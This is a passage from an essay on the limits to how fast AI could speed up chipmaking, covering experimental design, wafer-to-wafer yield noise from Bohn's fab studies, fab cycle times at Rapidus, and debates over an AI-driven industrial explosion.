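where t is the dose time of the first gas, G is the limit and k is the speed of the reaction. Two exact measurements determine both unknowns. Suppose half a second gives 0.393 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) and one second gives 0.632. Then k is 1 and G is 1, and a chemist can predict that three seconds will give 95 percent of the limit. The second gas adds one more unknown and one more run. On a simulated process with these constants, o3 took 21 runs without hints, so a better reasoner could have saved most of them.

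But this works only if she uses the right formula. In another of Yanguas-Gil's simulated processes, a slow second reaction contributes a fifth of the growth. Doses of half a second and one second give growth of 0.813 and 0.921. Using the formula for one reaction, the chemist would conclude that the growth limit is 0.94 and that a dose of 0.74 seconds reaches 95 percent of it. The real limit is 1, and 0.74 seconds reaches only 88 percent of it. She would need at least one more run, at a long dose, to discover the error, and four runs in all to measure the four unknowns.

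Humans also waste information through poor experimental design. Lam's engineers changed only one or two settings in 95 percent of their choices. If an engineer tests seven settings with a baseline run and one run that changes each setting, she estimates each effect from two results. A balanced plan also uses eight runs, but each setting is high in four and low in the other four. All eight results then contribute to every estimate, which makes each estimate twice as precise. The plan assumes that the settings' effects add together. Statisticians worked out such plans decades ago, but engineers often don't use them, partly because a single run is harder to interpret.

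A better reasoner would also learn more from each wafer, for example by using the whole shape of a trench instead of six measurements of it. But there is a physical limit to what one run can test, because in most chambers all the trenches on a wafer get the same gas, pressure and power, even if their widths vary.

If Anyone Builds It uses Einstein as its example of a mind that needed little data, but the example fits manufacturing poorly. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. The theory had no adjustable constants he could use to fit the orbit, so the match was strong evidence, and careful thinkers had good reason to accept the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919. An etching simulator has so many coefficients that a good match proves much less, and no amount of thought can reduce prediction error below Xu and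 Raginsky's lower bound.

### Why some trials have to be close to the target

Kanarik and colleagues argue that even an optimiser with good prior knowledge will always need new data near the target of a process with tight tolerances, because interactions between several settings matter most there. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that even all the historical data in the world might include too little from the small region that matters. Every job differs in its layers or its machine, and the same recipe will probably give a slightly different result three years later because of variables nobody tracks.

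This is a good reason to expect that the number of trials won't fall to zero, but it could still fall a lot. Suppose the first recipe misses the target depth by 40 nanometres and the allowed error is 2. The engineer adjusts one setting, using an estimate of its effect. If the estimate is 30 percent off, each correction leaves about 30 percent of the miss, so she needs three corrections to bring it from 40 to 12, 3.6 and then 1.1. If the estimate is only 4 percent off, one correction brings the miss down to 1.6.

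If the target allowed an error of only 0.2 nanometres, the first engineer would need five corrections and the second two. Better knowledge at least halves the number of corrections in both cases. The real numbers would be higher, because there are six measurements to satisfy and correcting one can disturb another. No one can correct differences smaller than the process noise.

Even a perfect prediction needs one run to confirm it. GPT-5 still ran about five experiments on the simulated deposition process when its starting guess was good enough, because it had to check that longer doses made no difference. In a factory, engineers repeat these last few runs for every new stack of films and every new machine.

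## What sets the minimum time and cost of the remaining experiments

In a working fab, a single run often can't confirm a prediction, because wafers processed with the same recipe in the same batch finish with quite different yields. A 1 percent improvement is hard to see in that variation, so the engineer has to repeat the comparison until the random differences average out.

### How often noise hides an improvement

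Fabs usually test a change with a split-lot experiment. A batch of about 25 wafers, called a "lot", goes through the fab together, except that at the step in question half the wafers get the old recipe and half get the new one. An engineer then compares the average yields of the two halves. A problem that affects the whole lot affects both halves, so it can't mislead her, but differences between wafers within the lot still can.

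Bohn measured those differences in his 1995 study of five chip plants. Two of the plants supplied data from several dates, which gave him ten cases. His measure of noise, s, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of die yield within a batch, which is roughly the percentage by which a typical wafer differs from its batch's average. It ranged from 0.094, or about 9 percent, to 0.391. The engineers were looking for much smaller effects, since most improvements after a product's first year were worth 0.5 to 3 percent.

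Bohn then simulated experiments on these data. He randomly drew two groups of 12 wafers from one real batch and compared their average yields. Both groups had received the same treatment, so any difference was due to chance. He assumed that an engineer would adopt a new recipe whenever its half of the batch had the higher average yield. By repeating the draw hundreds of times for each case, he estimated how often chance would have outweighed a real improvement of a given size.

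| True improvement in yield | Wafers in each half | Missed in the least noisy case | Missed in the noisiest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 37.5% | 47% |
| 3% | 12 | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 12 | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 3 | 6.5% | 34% |

In the noisiest plant, a full-batch experiment was only a little better at detecting a 3 percent improvement than a coin toss, which would miss half of all improvements.

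Real experiments probably went worse than Bohn's simulated ones, because he used normal production batches. Experimental batches need special handling, and one of his informants estimated that staff misprocessed up to a third of special batches.

### How many batches it takes

The standard remedy for noise is a bigger sample. If one wafer's noise is s, the average of N wafers has noise s/√N, and the difference between two such averages has noise s√(2/N). In one of Bohn's cases, plant A after a year and a half of production, s was 0.196. With 12 wafers on each side, the noise of the comparison is 0.08, eight times the 1 percent improvement the engineer is looking for.

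Averaging over B batches divides that noise by √B. The new recipe has a 90 percent chance of coming out ahead if its true improvement, d, is 1.28 times the noise that remains, because 90 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its middle. Solving for B gives

B = (1.28 × s × √(2/N) / d)²

For plant A this comes to about 105 batches. Bohn gives 148 for the same plant, and his ten cases range from 41 to 630.

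The formula gives too low a number because it assumes that every wafer survives and that every batch is equally noisy. If one wafer in 12 breaks on each side, 105 batches become about 114. Uneven noise adds more because B depends on the square of s, so a few very noisy batches raise it a lot. In an invented example where half the batches have an s of 0.1 and half have 0.292, the average is still 0.196, but the engineer needs about 130 batches, or 142 with the broken wafers. Uneven noise also seems to matter in Bohn's data, where plant C in its third year had the same average noise as plant A and needed 184 batches.

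A product that runs at 500 wafers a week uses 20 batches a week, so detecting one improvement of 1 percent would take its entire output for more than seven weeks if the test needs 148 batches, and for over seven months if it needs 630. Under the simple rule, the engineer would also adopt many useless changes, since a change that does nothing has an even chance of looking better. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, she would replace 1.28 with 2.92, which would raise plant A's 105 batches to about 550.

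Because d is squared, large improvements take far fewer batches to detect. At the same noise, an improvement of 5 percent needs about four batches, while one of half a percent needs 420. Engineers on a new process therefore see their first successes quickly, even though noise is usually highest then, and spend the later part of the ramp on changes they can barely detect. Bohn expects the ratio of improvement to noise to rise at first, as engineers reduce the noise, and then to level off or fall as only small improvements remain.

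The fab can sell most of the wafers in an experiment, so the main cost is the risk that the new recipe is worse. If the recipe lowers yield by 5 percent, a 148-batch experiment that uses it on 1,776 wafers loses the equivalent of about 89 wafers. Advanced wafers now sell for $20,000 to $30,000 each, according to the analyst firm Futurum's note *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, so the loss would be around $2 million.

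### Getting more from the same wafers

Better thinking can reduce these numbers in several ways, though each needs something to be true about the process.

The cheapest option is to test several changes in the same batches with a factorial design, the same kind of balanced plan that tests seven settings in eight runs. If 24 wafers in each batch are split into eight groups of three, each change is applied to 12 wafers and left out of the other 12, so 148 batches are enough to test all seven changes. Testing any one change still takes just as many batches. With only eight combinations, the estimate for each change is also mixed up with the interactions within three of the 21 possible pairs, so an interaction between pressure and gas flow could look like an effect of temperature. Sixteen combinations would separate the effects of single changes from those of pairs. Staff also have to send eight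 groups of wafers by different routes through as many as seven steps without mixing them up.

She can also correct for differences she has measured. Suppose the fab recorded each wafer's film thickness and position in the chamber, and these explained half of the variance in yield. Subtracting their predicted effect would halve both s² and B. If the records explained 90 percent of the variance, the number of batches would fall from 105 to about 11. An AI that read every sensor log might explain far more of the variance than engineers do. But the analysis must not correct for anything that the new recipe changes. If the recipe works by making the film more even, subtracting the effect of evenness also subtracts the improvement.

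Bohn also mentions giving more weight to the quieter batches when averaging. In the invented mixture above, the best weights would cut the number of batches needed from 130 to about 49. In practice the engineer would gain somewhat less, because she has to estimate each batch's noise from its own two dozen wafers, but she needs no extra wafers.

Ordinary production provides free comparisons, which Bohn calls natural experiments. Most fabs own several copies of a machine, so an analyst can compare wafers processed on different copies. But the wafers weren't assigned at random. If one machine ran mostly at weekends, its lower yield might be due to the weekend staff. A wide search also turns up coincidences. If an analyst checks 2,000 variables that have no effect, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will flag about 100 of them. Production records also contain little about settings the fab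 avoids, so they are more useful for suggesting experiments than for replacing them.

The biggest gain may come from reducing the noise. Plant A's noise fell from 0.196 to 0.094 in two years, and the number of batches it needed fell from 148 to 41. Plant G, a foreign subcontractor, made the same product by the same process, and its noise was already 0.1 before the plant had qualified for production. Much of plant A's noise was evidently avoidable. Bohn suggests that early in a ramp, managers should put reducing noise ahead of raising yield when the two conflict. But engineers may need experiments to find what causes the noise, and progress isn't steady. Plant C's noise fell by a third in six months, rose again, and didn't return to its earlier low until the third year, although yields improved throughout.

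A good theory can also reduce the number of test wafers needed. Suppose an engineer predicts from her understanding of etching that a change will raise yield by 1 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and her past predictions have been as accurate as she claimed. Since one batch measures the improvement with a standard deviation of 8 percent, she would need 64 batches to measure it as precisely as she can already predict it. A much better reasoner would probably save the most experiments through such predictions, but an overconfident one would probably also do the most damage through them. The language models that kept avoiding the best ligand, for example, were relying on prior knowledge.

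### How long one round takes

Fewer wafers don't necessarily mean an earlier answer. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, then

total time ≥ number of dependent rounds × length of one round

In a fab, the length of a round is mostly the cycle time, the time a wafer takes to go from the first step to the last. An article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated gives a rule of thumb of one to two days for each mask layer (each pattern the fab prints and processes), and one to five months in all. It quotes a 2021 statement by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, that the average was 12 weeks and that advanced processes could take 14 to 20. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days for a typical 2-nanometre wafer.

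Wafers spend most of that time waiting in front of machines. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random at one machine, the average time a job spends there is

time = t / (1 − u)

where t is the processing time and u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 90 percent busy, a job that needs one hour takes ten, and at 80 percent it takes five. Real fabs schedule wafers better than this, but the trade-off is the same. In the model, a fab could halve its cycle time by giving up a ninth of its output, and with machines that cost so much, managers usually prefer the output.

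A fab can give experimental batches priority in the queue, and engineers call these priority batches hot lots. Each hot lot makes the other batches wait longer, so this works only while hot lots are rare.

Rapidus, a young Japanese chipmaker that plans to begin mass production in 2027, is trying to make the whole line faster. Van Gerven reports that it promises 50 days for a normal 2-nanometre batch and 15 for a hot lot, though these are still company targets, not results from a fab running at volume. In most fabs, some machines treat many wafers at once, so wafers wait for a full load. Rapidus avoids this wait by processing every wafer singly. Slides by Ishimaru, of Rapidus, show a simulation from 2000 in which this kind of change cut cycle time by 40 to 60 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that some tools will get through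 fewer wafers, that the equipment costs more, and that cycle times could even get longer.

If Rapidus succeeds, it will be able to run about seven full rounds a year with normal batches and 24 with hot lots. A typical 2-nanometre fab can run three without hot lots. Futurum says that reaching a commercial yield takes about a year at advanced nodes, and that Rapidus hopes to do it in three to six months. Three rounds take about a year at 120 days each and five months at 50 days each, so Rapidus could meet its target without learning more from each round than other companies do.

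Another way to shorten a round is to skip most of the process. In a short-loop test, engineers run only the few steps they want to study and measure something other than the final yield. At a day and a half per mask layer, a loop of three layers takes less than a week. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus had results from its first 2-nanometre transistors 12 days after the first batch entered the fab. Since even its hot lots are supposed to take 15 days to complete the full process, those wafers presumably lacked most of their wiring.

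A short loop can also avoid much of the noise. Suppose a change lowers the resistance of a wire by 3 percent, and resistance varies by only 2 percent from wafer to wafer. By the same formula, two wafers on each side are enough. Yu, Maung and colleagues (1995), in *Use of short-loop electrical measurements for yield improvement*, recommended such measurements when variation across and between wafers was becoming a serious problem at many steps. But the engineer must already know that resistance matters for yield and that the skipped steps won't undo the gain. Bohn notes that methods like this are not always possible because they need more knowledge than a split-lot experiment.

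Long cycle times also make it hard to use a standard method of saving wafers, which is to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. A fab that starts 20 batches a week has started all 148 after seven and a half weeks, but the first batch finishes after 17 weeks, when there are none left to cancel. The engineer could start fewer batches and wait for the results, but that would add another round to the experiment.

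The rest of a round is the time people spend analysing results and planning the next test. If wafers take 50 days and this work takes another 10, eight rounds take 480 days. An AI that did the work instantly would save 80 days, and one that also needed only four rounds would finish in 200. Once analysis and planning are a small part of each round, speeding them up further saves little time, and an AI can save much more only by needing fewer or shorter rounds.

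### Which searches can run in parallel

Sometimes a company can reduce the number of experimental rounds by paying for more wafers. Suppose a film cracks above a certain temperature, and an engineer wants to locate that temperature within one of 100 equal intervals. If she tests one wafer at a time and halves the range after each result, she needs seven rounds. If she tests several wafers at different temperatures in each round, she needs fewer rounds.

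| Wafers per round | Rounds | Wafers in total | Time at 50 days a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 350 days |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 100 days |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 50 days |

The plan that uses the fewest wafers takes the longest. At $20,000 or more each, 99 wafers cost around $2 million, which is worth paying if launching ten months earlier would earn the company more than that. The engineer can test all the possible answers at once in this search because she knows them before she starts.

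Faults in a new process often hide one another. If a die has a broken wire, it fails the final test, and nobody learns that its transistors also leak. Suppose ten problems each hide the next, and each has five possible fixes. Solving them in order takes ten rounds of five wafers. To solve them all in one round, an engineer would need a wafer for every combination of fixes, or 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million), and would have to list fixes for problems she hasn't seen.

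A better reasoner could do something in between. If it can guess the next problem, it can include a few likely fixes in the current round and skip a round whenever a guess is right. Engineers also put test structures on the wafer to measure the transistors even when the wiring fails. Intel's test of back-side wiring on older transistors had the same purpose. These methods remove some of the sequential steps, but only where someone suspects which problem the current fault is masking.

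Some experiments are slow because they measure how long something lasts. If a customer needs a chip to last ten years, engineers heat it to make it age faster, and then need to know how much the heat speeds up aging. Nobody has measured this for a new material, and measuring it also takes time.

Experiments can't test a variable that nobody has listed, whether the runs are done in parallel or in sequence. If the list is complete, a search can take very few runs. For example, 11 runs are enough to search 2,000 variables if exactly one matters and there is no noise. Each variable gets its own 11-digit binary number. The first run changes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second changes every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of affected runs gives the number of the variable that matters, and all 11 runs can be done in parallel. This wouldn't work in a real fab,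 because changing about 1,000 variables at once would ruin the wafer, and a small effect would disappear in the noise.

Engineers can protect a comparison from unlisted variables by choosing at random which wafers get the new recipe. Humidity, for example, then won't systematically favour either recipe, though it still adds noise. An unlisted condition that never varies, such as the impurity in the old Fogbank, adds no noise either. An AI could think of more candidate variables than a human team would, but it would also have more to test.

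### Selling wafers or learning from them

Every experiment uses capacity that could be making chips to sell. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, by Terwiesch and Bohn, has managers choose again in each period how to divide capacity between experiments and production. An experiment costs the most early in a ramp, because prices are highest then, but what engineers learn early is useful for more of the product's life.

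For example, suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers a month at a yield of 40 percent. A wafer on which every die worked would sell for $20,000 in the first month, and the price falls by $1,000 a month over the product's 12-month life. A set of experiments uses 100 wafers for one month and raises yield to 44 percent from the next month on.

| Month of the experiments | Sales lost | Sales gained later |
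|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800,000 | $6,160,000 |
| 6 | $600,000 | $2,760,000 |
| 11 | $400,000 | $360,000 |

In month 1 the experiments cost twice as much as in month 11, but the company gains 17 times as much from them. By month 11 they cost more than the company gains. If better planning let the engineers learn the same thing from 50 wafers, the cost in month 11 would halve to $200,000 and the experiments would again be worth running. So an AI that makes each experiment cheaper may lead a fab to run more of them.

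The example assumes that the experiments always succeed and that nobody can sell the experimental wafers. Terwiesch and Bohn consider how fast to run the line, because running faster causes more defects. They also examine what happens when managers misunderstand where learning comes from. For instance, a manager who believes that volume alone raises yield would see no reason to give up wafers for experiments.

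### Could AI make chip output grow much faster?

Some people who expect very capable AI also expect an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, faster and faster. They estimate that once AI can do all the thinking and robots can do all the physical work, the stock of machines could double about once a year with today's technology, and much faster later. Others think chipmaking would hardly speed up. One estimate is that an AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent over the next two or three years. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

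The two sides are partly answering different questions, since one considers a single industry in the next few years and the other considers the whole economy after robots mature. But they also disagree about several premises.

American factories produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so the optimists calculate that if all that output went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. They expect good management by AI to cut this to one. Today, though, people consume about 80 percent of what the economy produces and reinvest only 20, and at that rate doubling would take five times as long. The calculation also assumes that a dollar of output can become any machine, but only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines. Each costs around $300 million, buyers wait 12 to 18 months, and ASML's suppliers would have to grow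 before it could. If most equipment can double in a year but lithography machines take three, the output of advanced chips will grow at about the pace of the lithography machines. The sceptics seem right about this for the first few years, although a fab can get more chips out of the machines it already has. For example, raising yield from 50 to 80 percent gives a one-time gain of 60 percent more working chips.

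Building a new fab also takes 18 to 24 months on average, according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022). Rapidus, whose main selling point is speed, broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and started its first batch in June 2025, about 21 months after breaking ground. Mass production is due in 2027, so the ramp would take about as long as construction did. Optimists point out that companies have built ambitious factories in less than a year with enough effort, and that robots could work through the night. Sceptics reply that concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, but this is a weak example because builders start the next job before then, and airports repair runways overnight with fast-setting concrete.

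The sceptics' case seems weakest on labour. They argue that machines already run the wafers in a modern fab, and that a company can train a technician in anything from a couple of months to two years. Yet if a shortage of installers did delay TSMC's Arizona fab, as its chairman said, an AI that could guide ordinary workers through an installation would speed up construction. Optimists expect this kind of guidance to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply a doubling in each worker's productivity, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. Little of that applies to a leading fab, because it is already among the best-run factories in the world and extra workers don't make a lithography machine print faster.

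AI doesn't have to eliminate wafer runs to shorten a leading-edge ramp. A simulator that is right half the time, or an analysis that removes half the noise, would already save a good deal of time. Sceptics argue that engineers must run real wafers, that a run takes months, and that a leading-edge ramp has historically needed one to two years of runs. They say they would change their minds if AI could predict yield without running wafers. They also treat today's cycle time as nearly fixed, but most of it is waiting that managers accept to keep machines busy.

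The optimists' model also includes learning, since costs fall as cumulative output grows. The optimists disagree about how a much smarter mind would change the curve. Some expect a one-time gain. If the mind learned ten times as much from each unit, it would learn from the first thousand units what people learn from ten thousand. On an 80 percent learning curve, costs would fall at once to about 48 percent of what they would have been, then continue down at the old rate. Others expect a steeper curve, because an engineer who understands the theory can build a bridge correctly the first time, while people without it may need hundreds of failures. The savings in the split-lot experiment look more like the one-time gain, because factorial designs, corrections and weights each multiply the information from a wafer by some factor, and the engineer can use each of them only once.

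If the industrial explosion did come, the noise problem would shrink. Ten matching fabs could share the 148 batches, and each would start its part in less than a week. This would work only if the fabs were so alike that a change had the same effect in all of them. The wafers would still take weeks to go through the line, and finding ten faults, each hidden by the one before, would still take about ten rounds unless someone guessed a few of them in advance.
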